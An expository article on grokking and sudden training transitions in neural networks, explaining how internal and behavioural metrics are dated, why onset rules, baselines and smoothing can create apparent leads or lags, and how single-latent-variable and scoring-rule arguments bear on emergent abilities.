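# Lead and lag between internal and behavioural metrics around a training transition

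## Training transitions and two explanations of a sudden jump

A training transition is a short part of a training run in which some measure of a neural network's performance changes sharply. For example, a network may answer no better than chance for thousands of steps and then, within comparatively few more, answer almost perfectly. Over the same run, researchers can also measure the network's weights, its activations (the numbers its units compute on a given input), or what it does after they remove a part of it. These internal measures may change before, during or after the jump. Researchers often treat the order as evidence about whether the network itself changed abruptly or a slow change suddenly became visible.

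### A network that learns to add

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used the rest as a test set. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

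For every pair, the network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the right answer has the highest logit. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over pairs. A network that spreads its probability evenly has an accuracy of about 0.9% and a loss of 4.73. A network that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers can have a far higher loss, with an accuracy hardly any lower.

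Training consists of small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps and used every training pair at each one, so a step in their runs is also an epoch, or one pass through the training set. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the training loss keep enlarging it. Researchers later learn most of what they know about the middle of a run from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at individual steps.

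In these runs, training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. This is called grokking, when a network fits its training set early but performs well on unseen examples only much later, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the operation's table. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy showed very little improvement before step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up.

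A network can fit its training pairs by memorising them or by learning the rule, as Zhao (2026) illustrates in *From Approximation to Emergence* with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table can store those three facts but can't answer 2 + 4, whereas a network that has learned the rule gives 1. Both have zero training error, so they look the same on the training curve, and weight decay can keep changing the network long after that curve has gone flat. Evidence is mixed on how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), whereas Power and colleagues switched it off for their million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can start. The amount of data also matters a great deal. In one of Power and colleagues'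 tasks, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

Grokking looks sudden partly because its curves are often plotted on a logarithmic time axis. In Power and colleagues' figures, the climb in test accuracy could take up as much as nine tenths of the run, which would appear as a gradual slope on a linear axis. The steep part of Nanda and colleagues' main run, about 4,600 of 40,000 epochs, better fits the definition of a training transition. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and that how striking it looks often depends on the choice of metric. Researchers have studied it so much because they know the right rule in advance and can look for it inside the network.

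### Behavioural and internal metrics

Test accuracy and test loss are behavioural metrics because they are computed from the intact network's outputs. An internal metric is computed from the weights, activations or gradients, or from an altered copy of the network. The total size of the weights is a simple example.

Metrics computed on an altered copy of the network can be mistaken for behavioural ones, because they are often losses. In ablation, for example, a researcher deletes one component and computes the test loss of what remains. This loss is an internal metric because it comes from outputs the unaltered network never gives, and because the choice of what to delete rests on a theory of how the network works. Restricted and excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues devised for modular addition, are internal for the same reasons.

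A progress measure is an internal metric that tracks how far a mechanism has formed, even while behaviour is not changing. A mechanism here is the computation that takes the network from input to answer, such as a lookup or a rule. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism at the end of training and then compute them on earlier checkpoints.

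### Reorganisation and thresholded readout

One explanation of a sudden jump is reorganisation, in which the network switches from one mechanism to another comparatively quickly.

The alternative is a thresholded readout, a measure that stays nearly flat while an underlying quantity changes gradually, then moves sharply once that quantity passes some level. Zhao gives an example in which the probability on the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item while some wrong answer keeps a slightly larger share. Accuracy stays at zero while the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8. A slight further rise in the probability on the right answer then takes accuracy to 100%.

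The threshold in that example comes from the scoring metric. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked answer, so replacing it with loss removes the threshold. Critics of claims about "emergent abilities" in language models have made much the same point. But in two grokking runs, switching to loss does not reveal steady improvement. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the test loss also stays flat for thousands of epochs and then drops suddenly. In Power and colleagues' division run, it gets worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it improves. If a gradual change lies behind these curves, something other than the scoring rule must be hiding it.

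It could be hidden within the network. The output layer, the final linear map from the network's internal representation to its logits, may not yet make use of structure that the earlier layers have built. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a linear probe to look for this. The probe is a fresh linear classifier trained on the frozen activations just before the output layer, and its accuracy measures whether the classes are linearly separable there, whatever the network's own output layer makes of them. High probe accuracy beside low test accuracy would locate the delay in the last step. (It would not show that the network ever comes to use the structure that the probe found, which takes an intervention to establish.)

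Competition between mechanisms can also hide progress. On an unseen pair, a half-formed rule raises the logit of the right answer, while leftover memorisation changes the logits of all the answers more or less arbitrarily. The right answer has the highest logit only when the rule's contribution outweighs the memorised ones. Barez and colleagues say that in modular addition, the network still relies on memorisation while the general mechanism develops, and test performance jumps once that mechanism dominates and the memorising parts have gone. How flat the test loss stays before the jump depends on the memorised contribution. If that contribution holds steady while the rule strengthens, the loss should improve somewhat early on.

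Zhao points out that the two explanations are compatible. A network might assemble several ingredients slowly and then combine them quickly. A threshold in the scoring rule could make an already quick change look more sudden. The memorising parts may also disappear much faster than the general mechanism formed, in which case the network does reorganise, but at the end of a long build-up.

### Hidden progress in parity learning

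The idea of a progress measure goes back to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network has to find. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate triples, and a guess with two of the three positions right is no better correlated with the label than a guess with none. For almost every architecture, the error plateaus for a long time and then falls rapidly.

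In the settings Barak and colleagues could analyse, the gradient at the start of training is already slightly stronger at the relevant positions than at the others, and training amplifies the difference. As a progress measure, they used the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which rises during the plateau. Their experiments also count against the other explanation, blind search, in which training wanders until it happens on the right positions. Blind search has no memory, so success would be most likely on the first try, and some runs should finish early. In a million trials, they saw no success near the start. The time to success also depended heavily on the random initial weights and much less on the random examples that followed.

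They could solve one simplified network exactly. It divides the input into k blocks with one relevant position in each, takes a weighted sum over every block and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1. Under idealised training the irrelevant weights never move, and each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For k = 3 that gives dw/dt = w², and so w = 1/(1 − t). With 100 positions per block, a normal approximation then yields roughly these values:

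| Time t | Relevant weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weight has doubled but the error has barely changed. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the fraction of training time spent at 49% error or higher approaches 1 as the blocks get larger.

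Thresholded readout explains part of the jump, because error counts only the sign of the output and hardly responds until w is comparable with the noise from the 99 irrelevant positions in a block, which is about 10. But w also accelerates. It takes half the run to go from 1 to 2 and less than a tenth of it to go from 10 to 100, because the relevant weights speed up one another's growth. So in this exactly solvable case, progress is continuous from the first step, as Barak and colleagues claim, but the network's internals still change much faster near the end.

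### The argument from order

Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a function of the training state, such as the weights, that predicts the time to success. Nanda and colleagues later described hidden progress measures as metrics that precede a transition, have a causal link to it and vary more smoothly than it does. The second description excludes metrics that move with the jump or after it, so hidden progress measures come first by definition. The causal link needs separate evidence. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen, and Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective.

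Intuitively, the order in which the metrics move should indicate which explanation is right. If internal metrics move first, the jump concealed gradual progress, whereas if everything moves together, the network reorganised. This argument has some appeal. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) covers 95 training runs, and the network never generalised before the measures of its internal representation had moved, which is hard to reconcile with a network that does nothing relevant until the jump.

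Still, the argument holds only if the internal metric tracks the mechanism responsible for the jump. In the same experiments, one internal metric compared the representation at each epoch with the same run's final representation. In one control condition the similarity was high even though no task structure ever formed, because the representation had frozen at memorisation and so resembled its own end state. Someone who didn't know this could easily have mistaken the high similarity for an early sign of the rule.

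It also assumes that the metrics are independent enough for their order to be informative. An ablated network's test loss is computed with most of the same arithmetic as the ordinary test loss, so the two may change together for reasons that have little to do with any reorganisation. A researcher who tries dozens of internal metrics will also probably find one that changes early.

In the runs of *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* with a built-in bias towards the task's true structure, a measure of how well the representation separates the answer classes began to rise thousands of epochs before the accuracy jump and finished rising as the jump took place. The internal metric therefore changes well before accuracy if it is dated by the start of its rise, but at the same time as accuracy if it is dated by the end.

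## How to date a change in a metric

To say which of two metrics changed first, a researcher needs a date for each change, and a metric that climbs over thousands of steps has no obvious one. An onset rule is a stated criterion that picks out a single step. The lead time of the internal metric is then

lead time = date of behavioural change − date of internal change

A positive value means the internal metric changed first, a negative value means it lagged, and a value within measurement error of zero is a tie. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order and calls the result a lag, so its positive values mean the internal metric changed second.

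### One pair of curves, several orders

Here is an invented example with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Outside the table, both curves stay flat.

| Step | Test accuracy | Internal metric |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 6% | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 15% | 0.12 |
| 7,000 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 8,000 | 55% | 0.70 |
| 9,000 | 85% | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.90 |
| 11,000 | 99% | 0.90 |

The simplest rule is to date a change to the first checkpoint at which the metric crosses a threshold. Suppose the internal metric first exceeds 0.25, which is 2.5 times its starting value, at step 7,000. If we date the jump in accuracy to the first checkpoint with at least 95% accuracy, it comes at step 10,000 and the internal metric leads by 3,000 steps. If we date it to the start of the rise, say the first checkpoint above 5%, it comes at step 5,000 and the internal metric lags by 2,000 steps.

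A half-rise rule dates a change to the first checkpoint where a metric passes the halfway point between its starting and final levels. Both metrics do this at step 8,000, so they tie. A change-point rule splits a curve in two, fits a constant level to each part and picks the split with the smallest squared error. It puts both changes between steps 7,000 and 8,000, so the metrics tie under this rule too.

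Cross-correlation gives a lead time without dating either metric, by finding the shift at which the two curves match best. One way to score the match is to multiply the two metrics' changes between neighbouring checkpoints and add up the products. The sum is 18.5 with no shift and 18.8 with the accuracy curve moved 1,000 steps earlier. So the internal metric leads by 1,000 steps, but the sums are so close that a little noise could change the result.

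The rules disagree because accuracy rises more slowly than the internal metric, starting earlier and finishing later. If the dates mark 5% of each metric's total rise, the internal metric lags accuracy by 2,000 steps. If they mark 95%, it leads by 1,000 steps, so no single lead time describes this pair of metrics.

Something similar may have happened in *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), which tracks the distance between answer classes in the network's second-to-last layer, relative to the spread within each class. In five runs, this ratio crossed its threshold between 200 and 2,000 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%. But in four of the five, accuracy was already between 32% and 99% 200 steps after the crossing, compared with about 1% for guessing. In those four runs, the ratio probably led the start of the accuracy rise by less than 200 steps, if at all, and could have crossed its threshold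 after the rise began.

### Fitting a curve

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit one S-shaped function to both training and test accuracy:

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t*)) + b

The error function, erf, runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The constants a and b match it to the range of the data, so for accuracy that rises from 50% to 100%, a is 1/4 and b is 3/4. The fit gives the midpoint's date, t*, and the sharpness of the rise, s. Miller and colleagues define the relative grokking gap as the test midpoint divided by the training midpoint, minus one. With a training midpoint at step 1,000 and a test midpoint at step 9,000, the gap is 8. The relative sharpness is the test curve's s divided by the training curve's.

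A fit uses many checkpoints, so one noisy evaluation affects it less than it would a threshold. A bad fit also suggests that the two curves have different shapes. Miller and colleagues tried the method on a linear model with known equations for its training curves, and on small networks learning parity with irrelevant random bits added to delay generalisation. In both cases, test accuracy rose less sharply as the gap grew.

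For accuracy that goes from 0 to 100%, the fitted curve reaches 95% about 1.16/s steps after its midpoint. If runs that generalise later also rise more slowly, they will have a longer lead when it is measured to the 95% point, even if the internal metric changes the same number of steps before the midpoint in every run.

The function fits best near the midpoint, so it is less useful for dating the start of a rise. Miller and colleagues also say their framework needs to be extended to cover runs in which training accuracy jumps immediately. They fitted only accuracy curves, and an internal metric that climbs and then falls back would need a different function.

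### Thresholds in use

Most work on early signals of grokking uses threshold rules. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) scores how many hidden units share the same strongest frequency in modular arithmetic, or the equivalent pattern in other tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the commutator defect, which is how far apart the weights end up when the updates from two batches of training data are applied in one order and then the other. The table compares their rules with those for Golwala's class-separation ratio.

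| Internal metric | Date of the internal change | Date of generalisation | Spacing of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-separation ratio | Above 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | Above 95% accuracy | 100 steps |
| Agreement between units | At least 0.50, either once or for 500 steps | At least 95% accuracy | 100 steps |
| Commutator defect | Above 10 times its baseline and above 20 | 98% accuracy for three consecutive evaluations | 100–500 steps |

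A held crossing requires the metric to stay past its threshold for several checkpoints, which matters most when the curve is unstable. In one run, Xu trained a small transformer at a high learning rate to track nesting depth in strings of brackets. Accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. The defect also crossed its threshold at step 900. Dating both metrics by their first crossing gives a tie, but Xu requires only accuracy to hold, which gives the defect a lead of 11,000 steps. This asymmetry can lengthen the defect's lead but never shorten it.

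Sivasankar dated the internal metric both by a single crossing and by a crossing that had to hold for 500 steps. In one set of 20 runs, a version of the agreement score led grokking in 9 when dated by a single crossing. With the 500-step requirement, the crossing held in 18 runs, and the score led in only 1 of them. A rule that requires the crossing to hold also has to specify whether the date is the first or last checkpoint of the stretch, which here would change the date by 500 steps.

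### Baselines and false alarms

A rule that compares a metric with a baseline usually can't date a change before the baseline ends. Golwala's baseline is at step 3,000 and the next measurement is at step 3,100, so the earliest change the rule can date is at step 3,100. In a run trained on half the data, accuracy passed 95% and the class-separation ratio crossed its threshold at that step. Golwala concludes that the two changes happen almost together when data is plentiful. That may be true, but the rule could not have detected a positive lead in this run.

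The choice of baseline can also create an apparent lead. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) flags a change when a metric rises three standard deviations above its average over the first W steps. One of its metrics, which measures how strongly the first layer's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, crossed this threshold at the first logged step after the window in nearly every run. Its median lead was 10,000 steps with W = 2,500, 7,500 with W = 5,000 and 2,500 with W = 10,000. Lead and window add up to 12,500 in each case, so the choice of window determined the lead. The metric also crossed the threshold in all five runs with random labels, which never generalised. Of 63 combinations of metric, window and threshold on this network, only one flagged every grokking run early without a false alarm, and the paper reports this result as exploratory.

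Xu's baseline is the median of the first three measurements. In four of the bracket runs, the defect's onset is at step 200, which can't be later than the third measurement, so the change falls within the baseline period.

Lowering a threshold generally gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports lead time together with the false-positive rate and a confidence interval. Its lead times cover only runs with a correct alarm, so an average lead time doesn't reflect how many transitions the detector missed.

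### Checkpoints, smoothing and logarithmic axes

With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a recorded crossing can be up to 100 steps late. If both metrics use the same checkpoints, the lead can be wrong by up to 100 steps in either direction. A late internal date shortens the lead and a late behavioural date lengthens it, so if the spacings differ, the possible error is larger in one direction than the other. Coarse spacing can also hide differences between runs. Sivasankar planned to control for when each network memorised its training set, but every run on a given task reached that point at the same checkpoint.

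Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints every 500 steps in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. Their internal metric measures how clearly the network's vectors for the numbers form a loop, and they describe it as rising at the grokking step. Truong notes that their cross-correlation analysis puts test accuracy about 1,000 steps ahead of this metric. That gap is only two checkpoints, so a lag found in the analysis can look like a tie on a plot.

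Smoothing also shifts the apparent date of a change. An average over the previous 2,000 steps delays a steady rise by about 1,000 steps. If a metric jumps at step 10,000, a centred 2,000-step average starts to rise early, at step 9,000. Smoothing only one of two metrics can therefore create a lead or a lag between them.

On a logarithmic axis, the distance between two dates depends on their ratio. A lead of 1,000 steps looks large between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but almost disappears between steps 49,000 and 50,000. Dividing the lead by the date of generalisation, as Xu does, can also mislead, because anything that happens early in a slow run scores close to 100%. In Xu's slowest run, the defect crossed at step 3,000 and the network generalised at step 115,000, a lead of 97.4%.

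### Unequal starting levels

Two metrics may also start at different values, which makes a shared threshold easier for one of them to reach. This happened in Sivasankar's experiments on multiplication modulo a prime, where the agreement score depends on the order of the answers. Modulo 5, for example, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. If the answers are listed in this order, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions, counted from zero, so structure the network uses for multiplication can show up as simple frequencies. The same structure looks scrambled in the natural order 1, 2, 3, 4. Sivasankar computed the score from the same activations in both orders and compared when each score reached 0.50.

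Sivasankar computed the score for 200 untrained networks to get a null distribution, the range of values expected without any learning. At modulus 97, its 95th percentile was 0.24 in the powers order and 0.05 in the natural order. A threshold of 0.50 therefore requires a rise of 0.26 above these percentiles in the powers order and 0.45 in the natural order. Replacing the activations with random noise gave only 0.02 in the powers order, so noise would have been a poor reference. An earlier version of the paper made its null distribution by shuffling labels, but that distribution had almost no spread (a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶), and Sivasankar withdrew the test.

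The equal-rise correction sets each threshold at the metric's untrained 95th percentile plus a common amount. Adding 0.26 gives thresholds of 0.50 and 0.31. With five amounts between 0.10 and 0.35, the powers order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs at each of three primes. The correction mattered more on a task about the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon. With the fixed threshold, the score in that task's own terms came ahead of the score from randomly ordered answers in 18 runs and behind it in 1. With equal rises, the two no longer differed significantly.

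Comparing equal rises is not perfectly fair either. Even a perfectly organised layer typically scores only about 0.35 in the natural order, so the larger thresholds are close to the maximum score.

### Runs that end too soon

When a run ends before a metric has crossed its threshold, the date is censored, meaning researchers know only that any crossing would come after the last checkpoint. Leaving such runs out biases the average. At modulus 97, the natural-order score never held its threshold in 9 of Sivasankar's 20 runs. In the other 11 it lagged grokking by 1,327 steps on average, but the 9 runs left out may well have had longer lags. When comparing two versions of the score, Sivasankar counts a version that never crosses as coming second, which preserves the order without assigning a made-up date. Xu reports a positive lead in 11 of 11 runs on a task that turns commands into sequences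 of actions. A twelfth run also generalised, but its defect never met the onset rule.

Censoring also affects rules that depend on a metric's final level. Truong tracks the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the network's vectors for the numbers use. Truong dates the change to the first step after generalisation at which the rank has completed 90% of its remaining drop, so this rule can't give a lead. On modular addition, the median lag is 11,500 steps with an 80% threshold and 24,750 with a 95% threshold. In some runs the rank levelled off after generalisation and then fell again much later, so a shorter run would have given the wrong final level. Truong checks that the final level is stable and flags runs that are too short.

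*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) estimates the final size of the weights from 30 logged points that vary by less than 1% and come at least 1,500 steps after grokking. If there are no such points, it averages the last 10 points of the run. This always gives a value, but readers need to know which runs used the fallback.

### What to report

Researchers who claim that one metric changes before another should give the onset rule for each metric, including any baseline, hold or smoothing, and say whether they fixed it before they saw the runs. Golwala chose thresholds on a single separate seed and then kept them constant. Researchers should also report the checkpoint spacing and the lead time for every seed, because the order can reverse in some runs even when the average dates differ. In Golwala's eight main runs, the class-separation ratio crossed its threshold 500 to 1,300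 steps before accuracy passed 95% (mean 950, standard deviation 250), at a resolution of 100 steps. If both orders were equally likely, all eight runs would agree less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratio crosses its threshold first, but it doesn't settle whether the ratio also starts to rise first.

Negative lead times should stay in the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy and sets negative delays to zero. That suits its aim of finding the smallest model that groks on every seed, but doing the same to lead times would bias their average towards a lead. A report should also count the censored runs and the false alarms in runs that never generalised.

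The spread across seeds doesn't include uncertainty from the rule itself, so it helps to repeat the analysis with other reasonable rules. Truong varied five settings one at a time on two tasks. The lag ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to generalise, but it never fell below 10,000 steps.

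## How one gradual process can produce a lead, a tie or a lag

An internal metric can lead in every run, under every reasonable onset rule, even if no part of the network changed before any other. A single quantity that grows steadily during training can make one metric rise before another, because the two respond to different amounts of it.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows smoothly, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears a metre. With another hurdle at half a metre, the same training would produce two sharp rises, and the one for the lower hurdle would always come first.

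### One latent variable, two metrics

Let z be the quantity that grows. It is a latent variable, which means researchers infer it from other measurements instead of observing it directly. Let A be an internal metric and B a behavioural one, both increasing functions of z:

A(t) = f(z(t)) and B(t) = g(z(t))

The functions f and g are fixed, so a given z produces the same A and B at any step of any run. Suppose that, under the onset rules, A's change begins when A reaches a level a, and B's begins when B reaches a level b. Since f is increasing, A reaches a exactly when z reaches the value z_A for which f(z_A) = a. Likewise, B reaches b when z reaches z_B, where g(z_B) = b. Because z only rises, the internal metric leads if z_A is smaller than z_B, ties if they are equal and lags if z_A is larger.

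So the order depends only on the functions and the chosen levels. The speed of learning changes only the size of the lead. If z rises by r per step, the lead is (z_B − z_A)/r steps, so a run that learns half as fast has a lead twice as long. One latent variable would therefore produce the same order in every seed, so a consistent order is no evidence of two separate processes.

### Ten tokens at once

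Suppose a network has to produce ten-token answers, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. The probability of getting each token right rises linearly with training time t, as p(t) = t/10,000. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right, called exact match, is p¹⁰. Suppose also that an internal metric depends on twenty parts all working at once, each independently with probability p, so the metric equals p²⁰.

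| Metric | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy, p | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Exact match, p¹⁰ | 7,943 | 9,330 | 9,895 | 1,952 |
| Twenty-part metric, p²⁰ | 8,913 | 9,659 | 9,947 | 1,035 |

If each metric is dated by when it reaches its halfway point, per-token accuracy leads exact match by about 4,330 steps, and the twenty-part metric lags exact match by about 330 steps. An internal metric proportional to p¹⁰ would tie with exact match. Exact match rises about four times as fast as per-token accuracy, although the underlying process never speeds up.

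Most of that extra sharpness comes from the straight line, which takes p to 100% without slowing down. Real accuracies tend to level off near the top, as a logistic curve does:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 5,000)/1,000))

Per-token accuracy still reaches 50% at step 5,000, and it takes about 4,390 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. Exact match still lags, reaching 50% about 2,630 steps later, at about step 7,630. Its rise from 10% to 90% takes about 3,200 steps, which is 73% as long as per-token accuracy takes, compared with 24% on the straight line.

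Longer answers make the difference clearer. With 1,000 tokens, exact match on the straight line goes from 10% to 90% in 22 steps. On the logistic curve, the same rise takes about 3,090 steps, and exact match reaches 50% at about step 12,270. Near the top of the logistic curve, the error rate 1 − p shrinks by a constant factor every 1,000 steps. A longer answer needs a lower error rate, which the network takes longer to reach, but the rise takes almost as many steps as it does for a shorter answer. Requiring many things to go right at once is therefore a good explanation for why behaviour changes late. Whether it also explains why behaviour changes suddenly depends on how the per-token curve approaches its ceiling, which researchers can measure.

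### Sharpness depends on the scale

Whether z is gradual depends on the scale we choose for it. If z can serve as the latent variable, so can z³, log z or any other increasing function of it, as long as we adjust f and g to match. In the straight-line example, we could take exact match as the latent variable and call it q, which makes per-token accuracy q^(1/10). Every curve and date in the table stays the same, but the latent variable now rises sharply near the end of training, and per-token accuracy responds to tiny amounts of it.

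The simplified parity network that Barak and colleagues solved has the same ambiguity. Its relevant weight, w = 1/(1 − t), grows faster and faster, but the weight's reciprocal, 1/w = 1 − t, falls at a constant rate.

The right scale can straighten any continuously rising curve, so a smooth internal curve does not by itself prove that the mechanism is gradual. The choice of scale therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on how the curve looks. Logits are a reasonable choice in some cases because contributions to a logit add up, so equal increases in a mechanism's contribution raise the logit by equal amounts. Changing the scale does not change the order of two dates, as long as the levels that define the dates are converted to the new scale.

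*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a jump in a thresholded metric doesn't imply a jump in the underlying score. The proof assumes the score's 0-to-1 scale, so it doesn't show that this scale is the right one for judging how fast the mechanism changed.

Psychologists have a similar problem when they infer mental processes from test scores. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many arguments for separate processes assumed that scores are a linear function of the latent ability. The apparent separation can disappear under state-trace analysis, which assumes only that scores rise with the ability.

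### What one latent variable cannot produce

State-trace analysis plots one measure against another and leaves out time. Since A = f(z), we can recover z from A and write B = g(f⁻¹(A)). Each value of A then goes with exactly one value of B, so the points from all runs must fall on the same rising curve, however fast each run learned. The straight-line and logistic examples pass this curve-collapse test. Their training curves look different, but in both, exact match is 50% when per-token accuracy is 93.3%.

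A run in which exact match reached 50% at a per-token accuracy of 80% would not lie on the curve. This could happen if the network's mistakes were clustered in fewer answers, leaving more answers entirely correct. Exact match would then depend on the degree of clustering as well as on per-token accuracy.

The test requires comparing runs with different seeds, learning rates, model sizes or data. Within a single run, any two metrics that keep rising will trace a rising curve when plotted against each other, even if they track unrelated processes. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* makes the general point that several latent variables controlled by one variable also produce a single curve. In a training run, that controlling variable is elapsed time.

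*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* reports simulations in which two almost perfectly correlated latent variables produced a thin line, which widened into a ribbon as the correlation fell. Measurement noise also widens the line, so the spread between runs should exceed the spread between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint before anyone infers a second variable.

If two metrics are both increasing functions of one latent variable, they also can't rise together at one stage and move in opposite directions at another. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found something like this when they sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns at first cancelled out, so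 the average stayed flat until the easy questions began to improve again, when it rose sharply. Such a result can mean that there is more than one latent variable, but *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that it can also mean the assumption of increasing functions was wrong. In modular addition, where memorisation fades as a general mechanism takes over, two variables are a more natural starting point.

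The last test is to intervene. If f is strictly increasing, holding A constant also holds z constant, so B can't change. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued training language models on a new language, with and without some English in the data. Including English didn't affect validation perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text), but it was critical for the models' abilities in the new language. Perplexity and those abilities therefore can't both be fixed, strictly monotonic functions of one variable. The test is uninformative when a metric is flat, because z can change while accuracy stays at chance.

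When the curves collapse, one variable is enough to describe the metrics, but that variable may still have changed quickly. If z rose from low to high within a hundred steps, the points would still lie on the same curve, with few in the middle, and the change could well be a reorganisation.

### Curve collapse in language models

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues in effect ran a curve-collapse test on language models. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores on 12 tasks against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text. For each task, the points from all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve, as did those from 28 smaller models trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

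Eight tasks improved from the start. The other four, which are exam questions and mathematical word problems, stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. So at every model size that reached this loss, reading comprehension improved before exam scores did. A single variable, which pretraining loss tracks well, can explain this lead.

Smaller transformers show the same pattern with two abilities. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to continue a recalled sequence at a loss just above 0.1 and to resume one at about 0.065. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each ability appeared at about the same loss at every model size, so the two abilities appeared in the same order.

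The collapse depends on keeping the data fixed. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) compared models trained on different text collections and found that perplexity did not strongly predict how well a model learned from examples in a prompt. Du and colleagues likewise limit their claim to a fixed corpus, tokenisation and architecture. They found an exception even in published results for the LLaMA models, where the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing of the published curves may be responsible.

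### Emergent abilities and scoring rules

The best-known argument about thresholded readouts concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric.

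"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. Improvement looked smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. But the paper tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so neither metric could show how steep the improvement was in that range.

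Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate hand-labelled list, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a multiple-choice score that counts only the top-ranked option, though that share partly depends on how often the benchmark uses those two metrics. In a more direct test, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in networks trained to reconstruct images. The networks' error fell smoothly, but counting only images with an error below a cutoff made the improvement look like a sudden new ability.

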